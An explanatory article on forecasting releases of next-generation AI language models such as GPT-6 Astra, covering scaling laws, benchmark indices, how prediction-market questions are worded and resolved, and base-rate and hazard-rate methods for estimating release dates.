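# Forecasting the release of next-generation AI language models, and telling a capability plateau from a delay

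## What is being forecast: model generations, releases and plateaus

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process to produce answers, essays and computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The best-known series is GPT, from the American company OpenAI. The series began with GPT-1 in 2018 and reached GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

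Each whole-number step in such a series is a generation, while GPT-5.5 counts as an update to GPT-5. A frontier model is one at or near the best capability of any model at the time. Albergotti (2025) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models* that OpenAI began getting questions about GPT-5 almost as soon as it released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and during the wait many observers wondered whether AI progress had hit a "wall", the popular term for a supposed limit beyond which adding more of some input stops helping.

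### How developers train a model

Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the words that came next in the text. OpenAI trained GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on text from 8 million web pages (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The model was trained only to predict the next word, yet it could also translate and summarise a little. OpenAI took this as a reason to expect better results from larger models and more data.

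A model that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to make the model reason, follow instructions and act. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, people or programs score them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In 2023, post-training mostly steered abilities the model already had. OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement attributes the model's capabilities mainly to pre-training and adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not improve its exam results.

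That division of labour ended in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes larger pre-training and more reasoning as two separate routes to a better model. It reports that GPT-4.5, then the company's largest chat model, solved 36.7% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition without reasoning training, compared with 9.3% for its predecessor GPT-4o and 87.3% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

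Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. GPT-2 had over ten times as many parameters and as much data as GPT-1, so it needed roughly 100 times the compute. Until GPT-5, each whole-number generation used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. This is a rule of thumb, because outsiders had to estimate GPT-4's compute, which OpenAI never published. GPT-5 broke the pattern and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips.

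### Scaling laws

Developers kept paying for these increases partly because they could predict the loss a bigger run would reach. Loss measures a model's prediction error, and developers track it during training. At each word in a test text, they take the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and compute its negative logarithm. The loss is the average of these values. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero.

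A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the model's size, its data or its training compute. For compute, a common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L(C) is the loss at the end of training and C is the training compute. A and a are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. A sets the size of the part of the loss that more compute can remove, and the exponent a sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. If a were 0.05, 100 times more compute would cut the term A·C^(−a) by about a fifth.

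E is the irreducible loss, the part that remains however large C becomes. It exists because text is partly unpredictable. Dozens of words could reasonably follow "She opened the door and saw a", so even a perfect language model could not reach a loss of zero, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this exact by splitting the loss into two terms. The first is the loss of the best possible predictor, which depends only on the text or task. The second is the distance between the actual model and that predictor, and only this term responds to scaling.

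The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known use of such a law. OpenAI fitted the formula (written with different letters) to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, and without using its partial results, the company predicted the model's final loss very closely.

Most people outside a laboratory care more about whether a model can write working code or pass a law exam than about its loss, which is only a rough guide to such abilities. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of a programming test from models with a thousandth of the compute, but said some capabilities were still hard to predict. One example was hindsight neglect, a task in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this task until GPT-4 reversed the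 trend.

### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU consists of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems. Both have saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI's o3 got 93% on MMLU and its o4-mini got 99% on HumanEval, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. The group finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. This makes it hard to compare generations, because most tests on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score were useless by the time of GPT-5.

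The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method, which relies on models that have taken several of the same tests. GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of school-level word problems and 1% on a set of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems and 27% on FrontierMath, which is much harder again. Overlaps of this kind, over many models, are enough to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is:

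expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(s_b·(k_m − d_b))

In this formula, k_m is the model's capability, d_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and s_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and a ten-point gain should mean the same anywhere on it. The index covers 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score.

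Developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to popular benchmarks, and a model that is excellent in one narrow field may score low. The estimates are also rough. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, so a difference of a point or two between models means very little.

A plateau is a lasting stop, or near stop, in the improvement of a stated measure. Naming the measure matters because scores on one test can stop rising when models approach the maximum, which is called saturation and has happened with MMLU. Duration matters too, because improvement can pause and then resume. In the scores published by Epoch AI, the best score of any model rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Someone with those numbers in early 2024 could have announced a plateau, but by that December the best score was 16 points higher.

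### The releases so far

The table lists OpenAI's whole-number generations and two updates that often come up in arguments about progress. The ECI scores are for the standard version of each model and come from data Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release date | Access at first | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | Published as research | – |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | Public, but only a much smaller version | – |
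| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Research paper; outside access came later | – |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Paying ChatGPT subscribers; developers from a waiting list | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | ChatGPT Pro subscribers and developers | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | All ChatGPT users, including free ones | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Developers had to wait one more day | 158.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Selected organisations | – |

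Most of the dates come from OpenAI's own announcements, including *GPT-5 and the new era of work* (2025) and *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). GPT-1's date comes from a dated copy of the original post on Longterm Wiki, and GPT-3's from its research paper. The dashes mark models outside Epoch AI's data, which start in 2023 and end two days before Astra.

The third column shows that "release" can mean different things. A model is generally available once any member of the public can use it, free or paid. GPT-5 was generally available on its first day. Astra had a staged release, which reaches selected users first and the public later, after OpenAI had already slowed it down for extra safety testing. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got Astra about a day after launch, but Notebookcheck found it only in Work, a tool for longer jobs, and Codex, a programming tool, and not in their ordinary chat window. Staged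 release goes back to GPT-2. In May 2019 OpenAI released a medium-sized version to the public and shared the two largest with partners in AI and security, so that people had time to study the effects of each step.

### When, and how much better

Forecasting the next model means predicting both when it will come out and how much better it will be. The release date depends heavily on decisions inside one company, such as how long to test a finished model and which model gets the next number. OpenAI, for example, spent six months aligning GPT-4, or adjusting its behaviour to match what the company wanted. The size of the improvement depends instead on compute, data and training methods.

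People infer a plateau when the next whole-number model doesn't appear. For years this was reasonable, because each new number meant about 100 times more compute and a visible jump in ability. The inference fails for the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI released no whole-number generation in that time, but it did release o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score of any model rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 to 147.5 with OpenAI's o3-pro in June 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150 two months later. About nine tenths of the gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had therefore already come out under other names.

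The same figures help explain why GPT-5 could disappoint people. It scored 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, which is within the margin of error, but almost 24 points higher than GPT-4. GPT-5 is also far ahead of GPT-4 in time horizon, which the research group METR estimates as the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's time horizon at 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's at 36 times GPT-3's. Before GPT-5's launch, The Information had reported, in a passage Albergotti quotes, that the gains would not be comparable to those between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Whether that was right depends a good deal on which earlier model GPT-5 is compared with.

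Governments have practical reasons to want to know when new models will be released and whether a gap between releases reflects a delay or a plateau in capability. Setting up a rule or a public body takes years, and the models it will apply to may not exist yet. In 2019, OpenAI urged governments to measure progress in AI capabilities more systematically. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, notes that the European Union's AI Act now requires regular monitoring, and that policy makers have lacked a measure of AI capability they can understand and use.

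Investors face the same questions. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $40 billion by the end of the year. Data centres for later models also have to be paid for well before anyone can test those models.

For safety researchers, the timing of particular abilities matters most. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Tests and safeguards for such an ability need to be ready before the model is. OpenAI called predicting future capabilities an important and neglected part of safety in its GPT-4 announcement. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the ECI, and members of its safety and alignment team helped write the paper.

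## Wording a release question so that it can be settled

GPT-6 has several defensible release dates, because OpenAI gave different customers access to Astra on different days and later put the number 6 on other models too. Anyone who wants to score a forecast has to decide in advance which one will count, and write that into the resolution criteria, the rules for settling a forecasting question. Forecasters say a question "resolves" to yes, no or a date.

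Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock. If a clairvoyant given the question could not say whether the event happened, the wording needs more work.

Several forecasting sites have run questions on GPT releases. Metaculus collects probabilities and dates from its users and scores these forecasts. People bet real money on Polymarket and play money on Manifold, so the price of a "yes" share works as a probability. INFER, now called the RAND Forecasting Initiative, combines its users' forecasts.

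### Which event counts

An announcement is the easiest condition to meet. Manifold's *When will OpenAI announce o4?* required only an official announcement with information about the model's capabilities. Its author noted that a market on o3 with the same rules would have resolved yes for "before January 2025". OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st, 2026?* required OpenAI to announce the model and give commercial access to "at least some users", so a private programme for a few companies could be enough.

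Polymarket's *GPT-6 released by* (2025) requires access for the general public and excludes closed betas, which are trials by invitation. An open waiting list counts, though, so the market could resolve yes while most people were still waiting for access.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, a question about 2023, required GPT-5 to be generally available, meaning that anyone could use it, free or through a paid subscription. Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* also required the model to be free or available at a "reasonable cost", such as a ChatGPT Plus subscription. It excluded previews such as the test chatbots that appeared on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, before GPT-4o, and the early version of GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

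Differences in wording sometimes don't affect how a question resolves. On Metaculus, H559 (2023) asked when OpenAI would announce GPT-5, while *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public* (lbiii, 2024) asked about access. Both questions resolved to the same hour on 7 August 2025.

### Which name counts, and what if it changes

The simplest rule for settling a release question depends only on the model's name. In a 2025 Manifold market, for example, traders bet on whether OpenAI would announce a model with "GPT-4b" anywhere in its name. Anyone can check this in seconds, but they learn nothing else about the model.

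Most question writers want the version number to indicate a new generation, so they require the model to be a successor to the previous one. The RAND Forecasting Initiative expected the name GPT-5 but would have accepted another, as long as the model was the successor to GPT-4 and not an update such as GPT-4.5. Polymarket accepts a product named GPT-6, or one that people recognise as a successor to GPT-5 in the way that GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3, but it does not count "GPT-5.5 or similar".

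The succession clause is the weak point of both questions because neither defines a successor by anything measurable. Polymarket's comparison with GPT-3 and GPT-4 is of limited help. If it means a hundredfold increase in training compute, GPT-5 would probably not have qualified as the successor to GPT-4.

Once a company has disclosed a model, a question can be about that model, whatever name it is released under. OpenAI described Astra as its "next major model" on 1 August 2026, and Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026) opened the same day. Its rules covered any model with Astra in its name, and any other model that OpenAI or a consensus of credible reporting confirmed to be Astra. A product called GPT-6 would count only with that confirmation.

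Anyone who writes a question earlier than this has to guess how the naming might change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he was not sure the company would use the name GPT-5. Manifold's GPT-5 market therefore counted a model with a different name only if OpenAI made clear that it was the one everyone had been expecting. Manifold's o4 market allowed for skipped numbers, so o5 would have counted, and it had a separate clause for the possibility that OpenAI would merge o4 into GPT-5.

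Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) handles skipped numbers more neatly, by accepting any Astra model numbered 6.1 or higher. Its rules also require the word "Astra" in the name, which excludes GPT-6.1 Sol, a different model that OpenAI began rolling out on 29 September (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). A market that required only "GPT-6.1" in the name would have had to count Sol.

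The model may also never appear. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* would have been void if OpenAI had closed down, confirmed there would be no GPT-5, or failed to release it by 2030. If another company had bought OpenAI, the question would have applied to the new owner.

### Deadlines, and the 2021 question on GPT-4

A deadline needs an hour and a time zone. Metaculus uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) unless the author chooses another time zone. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?*, a copy of a Polymarket question, sets the deadline at 11:59 pm Eastern Time, which is 4:59 am UTC on 1 January. A model released between midnight and 4:59 am UTC that day would meet Orrery's deadline but miss a 31 December deadline set in UTC.

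A question that asks when a model will be released also needs an answer for a release after the last date the question allows. In June 2021, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* The median forecast of the 37 respondents was 21 August 2022. The question resolved as Ambiguous on 1 January 2023, ten weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4.

The most likely reason is that time ran out. Metaculus' *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)* (2020) had the same resolution date and also ended as Ambiguous, which suggests that both questions depended on GPT-4 existing by then. The label is misleading, because GPT-4 was clearly still unannounced. Metaculus now uses "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, and "Annulled", a label it introduced only in April 2023, when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed.

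Metaculus does not score ambiguous questions, so people who had expected GPT-4 in 2023 got no credit for being right. Such a rule also changes the best forecast. Suppose someone in 2021 thought GPT-4 had a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2022. If a later release voids the question, only the part of their forecast before 2023 can be scored, so the best median forecast for them to give is the date by which they see a 25% chance of release. The median of August 2022 may therefore be earlier than what people actually believed.

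An open upper bound avoids the problem. Metaculus gives the example of a question on the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster, which resolved as "later than 29 March 2022" when its date range ended. Later GPT questions mostly allowed more time instead. *When will GPT-4 be announced?* (dschwarz, 2022) opened five days before the question it replaced expired, and ran until the end of 2023. *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) has a limit of January 2029.

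### Who decides

Even careful wording leaves something to argue about. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. It turned out to be unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle the bet. The terms "available" and "general public" can cause the same problem in a question about a model's release.

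Only Metaculus administrators can resolve questions on the site, and they follow the written criteria even where the background text suggests a different answer. Moderators also review questions before they open. As *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* points out, many questions there still end up ambiguous, and the long criteria take more work to write and read. The creator of the Manifold market on GPT-5 kept the right to update the rules to fit "the spirit of the question". That helps when something unexpected happens, but it is hard on anyone who has already bet based on the old text.

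Polymarket relies on official information from OpenAI, checked against credible reporting, and settles bets through a system called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome, and others can dispute it. Timing matters because UMA judges a proposal on the information available when someone submits it. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution* gives the example of a market on the resignation of the head of Astronomer, a software company. Traders proposed an outcome on 18 July and others disputed it. The company confirmed the resignation the next day, but a "yes" still had to wait until the disputes cleared.

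A staged release makes this kind of mistake more likely. On 3 September 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) reported a launch in the headline and, further down, that paying users would get the model over the coming week. A trader who read only the headline could easily have proposed "yes" too early.

### Three sets of rules applied to GPT-6 Astra

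On 3 September OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, as Axios reported. The next day it began giving the model to Business customers and to subscribers on the $100 and $200 a month Pro plans (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). The $20 Plus plan followed later that day, California time.

| Rules | What has to happen | Date for Astra |
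|---|---|---|
| Manifold's GPT-6 market | Announcement, and commercial access for at least some users | 3 September |
| Polymarket's GPT-6 market | Access for the general public, with no closed beta | 4 September |
| Manifold's GPT-5 market, applied to GPT-6 | Broad release, free or at a reasonable cost such as Plus | 4 September in California, 4 or 5 September in UTC |

The table does not apply the markets' own deadlines, because Manifold's GPT-6 market had expired in June. The 3 September date is correct only if Daybreak Access counts as commercial; otherwise the answer is 4 September.

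The uncertainty about Plus comes from the time zone. When Hall last edited the article, at 19:50 UTC on 4 September, Plus subscribers were still waiting. Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus'a geliyor*, reported that they had access at 05:45 UTC on 5 September, when it was still the evening of 4 September in California. The rollout to Plus began between those times, so it started on 4 September in California but could have started on either 4 or 5 September in UTC.

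If a rule says "anyone", a strict reader could argue for a later date. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* explains that access spread gradually and that OpenAI compensated paying users for each day they went without the model. Altman called the rollout "messy". Counting the day a rollout starts is more practical, because a company usually announces that day and may never say when the last customer got access.

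Other reasonable rules move the date by weeks. If an announcement is enough and the question is about "Astra", the answer is arguably 1 August, when OpenAI disclosed the model and some of its mathematical results. If free users must have something called GPT-6, the answer is 8 October. According to OpenAI, free users got GPT-6 Luna that day, and Plus subscribers had received GPT-6 Sol in their ordinary chat window a day earlier. Astra appears in that window as GPT-6 Pro.

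### A forecast about a name is partly about marketing

Before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, observers expected a model code-named Spud to appear as either GPT-5.5 or GPT-6. Orion, an earlier model that many had expected to be GPT-5, had come out as GPT-4.5. Someone forecasting "GPT-6" while Spud was on the way had to estimate two things:

P(GPT-6 by the date) = P(model out by the date) × P(OpenAI calls it GPT-6, given that it is out)

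Suppose the forecaster was 90% sure that Spud would be out by the end of June and thought the two names equally likely. The chance of a "GPT-6" by then would be only 45%, ignoring any other model that might take the name. Better information about Spud's training would have improved the 90% estimate but helped little in predicting the name, which depended on what OpenAI wanted customers and investors to expect. An automated trader on Manifold, betting against a GPT-6 before June, called the choice between GPT-6 and a name like GPT-5.5 "a marketing decision".

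Prices from August 2026 give a rough idea of how much this can matter. On 14 August, Polymarket put the chance that Astra would be public by 15 September at 40%. A day later, its market on "GPT-6" by 15 September was at 21%, according to Orrery. Taken at face value, the two prices imply that traders saw about an even chance of OpenAI calling Astra GPT-6. The estimate is very loose because the GPT-6 market was thinly traded, with a wide gap between buying and selling prices.

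Someone who mainly cares about capability can leave out the model's name and ask when any OpenAI model will reach a stated score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That question needs its own rules about measurement, but its answer doesn't depend on what OpenAI names its models.

### A checklist

- Say who must be able to use the model, at what price and in which product. For a gradual rollout, count the day it starts.
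- If the company has disclosed the model, ask about that model under any name. If not, use a range such as "GPT-7 or higher", and say whether smaller versions count.
- Write down what happens if the company renames the model, merges it into another product or cancels it.
- Give the deadline with an hour and a time zone. For a "when" question, include "later than the last date" as a possible answer that earns a score.
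- Name the main source, a fallback and the person or body that decides.
- Try the rules on Astra's rollout before publishing them. If two people come up with different dates, rewrite the question.

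## Estimating a release date from past gaps and current signals

The simplest way to forecast a release date is to add the usual gap between releases to the date of the last one. For GPT-6 this gave a date nine months too late, but it was still a sensible place to start. A forecaster can then adjust the estimate using market prices, the stages of a model's development and the news.

### Step 1: find the base rate

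A base rate is how often, or how fast, similar events have happened before. Up to GPT-5, the gaps between OpenAI's whole-number generations were about 8, 15, 34 and 29 months. The median gap is 22 months, halfway between 15 and 29. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, that put GPT-6 in June 2027.

The few Metaculus users who forecast GPT-6 gave similar dates. In September 2025, the Metaculus page for H559's question on GPT-5 also listed a median date for GPT-6 of 6 May 2027, from 15 forecasters. By November, the median had moved to 19 March 2027, from 18 forecasters. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that the rollout began on 3 September 2026, only 13 months after GPT-5.

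Four gaps are too few to predict a single date, but they give a rough range. If the next gap comes from the same process as the earlier ones, with no trend, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from shortest to longest of the five. Each of these ranges therefore has a 20% chance: under 8 months, 8 to 15, 15 to 29, 29 to 34, and over 34. By this rule, GPT-6 had a 40% chance of arriving within 15 months, or by early November 2026. A September release was earlier than the median but not very surprising.

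The assumption of a single process is doubtful, since OpenAI published GPT-1 as research and launched GPT-5 as a product for all its users. The estimate also changes a lot when just one gap is added. Including the 13-month gap lowers the median by seven months, to 15 months, which puts GPT-7 in December 2027.

A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past events the forecaster treats as similar. Segreto's *The Release Clock* uses a broad class of 67 flagship models that seven companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto attributes much of this drop to more companies starting to release flagship models. OpenAI's releases also sped up, but less sharply, from one every 103 days in 2024 to one every 52 days in 2025 and one every 35 days in 2026.

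Widening the class of releases further makes the gaps even shorter. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation GovAI, counts 375 releases by four companies between June 2018 and May 2026, or about one every eight days on average.

The right reference class depends on the question. OpenAI's 35-day average is the relevant figure for whether it will release any major model in the next three months, which it almost certainly will. But using its 2025 average of 52 days to forecast GPT-6 would have given a date of September 2025, almost a year too early. The trend in the wide class is also hard to extrapolate. Segreto notes that part of the acceleration came from companies switching from a yearly flagship to frequent smaller updates, which they can do only once.

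### Step 2: turn probabilities into hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a period, given that it has not happened yet. If F(t) is the probability of a release by the end of month t, the hazard for that month is

h(t) = (F(t) − F(t−1)) / (1 − F(t−1))

The hazard for month t is the probability that the release falls in that month, divided by the probability that the model is still unreleased when the month begins. With an average gap of 21.5 months and no other information, the hazard would be about 5% a month.

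Prediction markets often supply the values of F. In April 2025, Manifold had a series of markets on GPT-5, one for each month, and *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* listed all their prices. A release counted once any consumer willing to pay could use the full-size model in at least four of nine named countries. The table shows the prices from about 13 April and the hazards calculated from them.

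| Month | Price for a release by the end of the month | Hazard for the month |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1% | 1% |
| May | 10% | 9% |
| June | 31% | 23% |
| July | 46% | 22% |
| August | 70% | 44% |
| September | 84% | 47% |
| October | 90% | 38% |
| November | 91% | 10% |
| December | 91% | 0% |
| January 2026 | 95% | 44% |

In April, traders gave the model a 46% chance of release by the end of July and a 70% chance by the end of August, so August itself had a 24% chance. If the model was still unreleased at the end of July and nothing else had changed, the chance of an August release should have risen to (70 − 46)/(100 − 46), or 44%.

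The last few rows are mostly noise. Traders can hardly have believed that a December release was impossible and a January one almost an even bet. Each price comes from a separate market, and when only 9 percentage points of probability remain, a small mismatch between two prices greatly changes the hazard.

### Updating after a month without a release

When a month passes with no release, the forecaster removes the probability that belonged to it and rescales the rest:

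new F(T) = (F(T) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

April prices implied a 70% chance that GPT-5 would come out before September. With no release and no news, that chance falls to 67% at the end of May, 57% at the end of June and 44% at the end of July. Forecasters who stay at 70% through the summer are therefore becoming more optimistic without noticing it.

This formula keeps the later hazards fixed, which isn't always right. A missed month may mean the whole schedule was too optimistic. If so, the later hazards should be lower too.

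A forecast based only on past gaps can move later even as the release gets closer. By April 2026, eight months had passed without GPT-6, which ruled out a gap as short as the one between GPT-1 and GPT-2. The four longer ranges from step 1 then had a 25% chance each, and the median release date moved from June 2027 to January 2028. OpenAI released the model five months after that April update.

Comparing the mechanical update with later market prices gives a rough idea of how much traders have learned. By 12 July 2025, a much larger Manifold market, with 599 traders, gave GPT-5 a 24% chance of release before August and a 75% chance before September. The hazard for August, meaning the chance of release that month if GPT-5 had not come out earlier, was therefore (75 − 24)/(100 − 24), or 67%. Without new information it would have stayed at 44%, so either traders had learned something since April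 or the April figure was poor.

### When two markets disagree

The April figure may well have been poor. In Manifold's market *When will GPT 5 be released?*, 38 traders bet on the exact month. Its prices implied a 29% chance of a release in May, compared with 9% in the ladder, and a better than even chance of a release before July, compared with 31% in the ladder.

Prices on the two pages may not be comparable, even though the saved copies are dated 11 and 13 April. The exact-month market still had March at 1% after March was over, so either its prices were older than the copy or nobody had corrected them. A month before, a trader had bought shares in May at 60%, so opinion on that month had already changed a lot.

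These markets were also tiny. *Will GPT-5 be released before Oct 2025?*, one of the markets in the ladder, had 19 traders and a total trading volume of 1,538 mana, Manifold's play money. Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, so one newcomer with a strong opinion could have moved the price a lot.

A market like this is about as informative as a survey of a few dozen enthusiasts, which is better than nothing but too imprecise to distinguish a 22% hazard from a 23% one. Grouping months together helps. If GPT-5 had not been released by the start of July, the ladder's prices implied a 77% chance of release by the end of September. Comparing hazards instead of raw probabilities also helps. For August, the exact-month market implied a hazard of 35% and the ladder 44%, a much smaller disagreement than the one over May.

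Bigger markets are better but still imprecise. On 13 July, Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* stood at 19%, while the market with 599 traders on almost the same event had stood at 24% a day earlier.

### Step 3: split the path into stages

Once a forecaster knows which stage of development a model has reached, the previous generation's release date matters much less. A model goes through pre-training, post-training, testing and launch, and each stage has its own typical length.

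There is a practical limit to how long pre-training can last. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but expects, for economic reasons, that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. If that trend continues, developers would reach the limit around 2027.

The training-to-release lag, the time from the end of main training to general availability, has varied much more. Epoch AI says the delay before a public announcement is often weeks or months. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, say OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months. They think competition has since forced companies to release models soon after training and evaluating them. GPT-5.5 fits that view, since OpenAI finished pre-training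 it, under the name Spud, around 24 March 2026 and released it on 23 April.

Some of the dates for outside testing are public. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected them with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results:

| Model | When outside testing began, or testers got access | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when OpenAI began recruiting testers | About 7 months |
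| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025, first version to METR | 4 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026, start of biosecurity tests by SecureBio | 3 weeks |

These dates help estimate how long the testing stage lasts, but they rarely give advance warning because most come from documents published at or after release. They also don't cover testing inside the company, and many models have no published dates.

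To illustrate adding up the stages, suppose a forecaster learns on 1 January that a company is partway through pre-training its next-generation model. The stage lengths below, in months, are invented. With these lengths, the average time from the end of pre-training to release is 4.5 months, between GPT-4's seven and Spud's one.

| Stage | Shortest | Likeliest | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
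| Rest of pre-training | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Post-training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Testing | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Launch, including any staged release | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 4.5 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

Each average is the mean of the other three figures in its row. This is correct for a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line to the most likely value and then falls in a straight line.

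Adding the most likely length of each stage gives a release in mid-August, while adding the average lengths gives late September. The averages give a later date because each stage can run late by more than it can run early. If the stages are independent, the chance of a release by mid-August is only about 10%, even though that date assumes the most likely length for every stage. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from mid-August to early November.

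Testers who find a serious problem may send the model back for more post-training, so one delay can lead to another. This makes the true range of release dates wider than it would be if the stages were independent. The range narrows once a stage is known to be over. If pre-training ends on 1 May, the average lengths of the remaining stages add up to 4.5 months, which puts the estimated release in mid-September.

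### Step 4: weigh the signals

A signal is useful if it is much more common before a release than at other times. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal | release this month) / P(signal | no release this month)

The 44% hazard for August is equivalent to odds of 0.79 to 1. If the name of an unreleased model turns up in a company's software in 60% of months with a release and 10% of other months, seeing it multiplies those odds by 6 and raises the probability to about 82%. If excited rumours circulate in 90% of release months and 60% of other months, hearing them multiplies the original odds by 1.5 and raises the probability to only 54%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a signal that is common whether or not a model is released should barely change a forecast, however exciting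 it is.

OpenAI's statements about specific models have been fairly reliable guides to when they would be released. In February 2025 its CEO, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4.5 was weeks away and GPT-5 months away. GPT-4.5 arrived about two weeks later and GPT-5 about six months later. In late March 2026 he said Spud was a few weeks away, and it took about a month. OpenAI described Astra as its next major model on 1 August 2026 and launched it 33 days later. But these are only a few cases, and "months" could mean a wide range of dates.

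**Rumours** have been much less accurate. All-In Predictions (2025), a site that checks forecasts made on the technology podcast *All-In*, records a speaker on 26 April 2024 passing on talk that GPT-5 would come out "any day, week or month". It came out more than 15 months later. According to an anonymous rumour in 2026, GPT-6 would arrive on 14 April, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 nine days after that date. The rumour was close on the timing but wrong about the name, so a bet on it in a market on "GPT-6" would have lost money.

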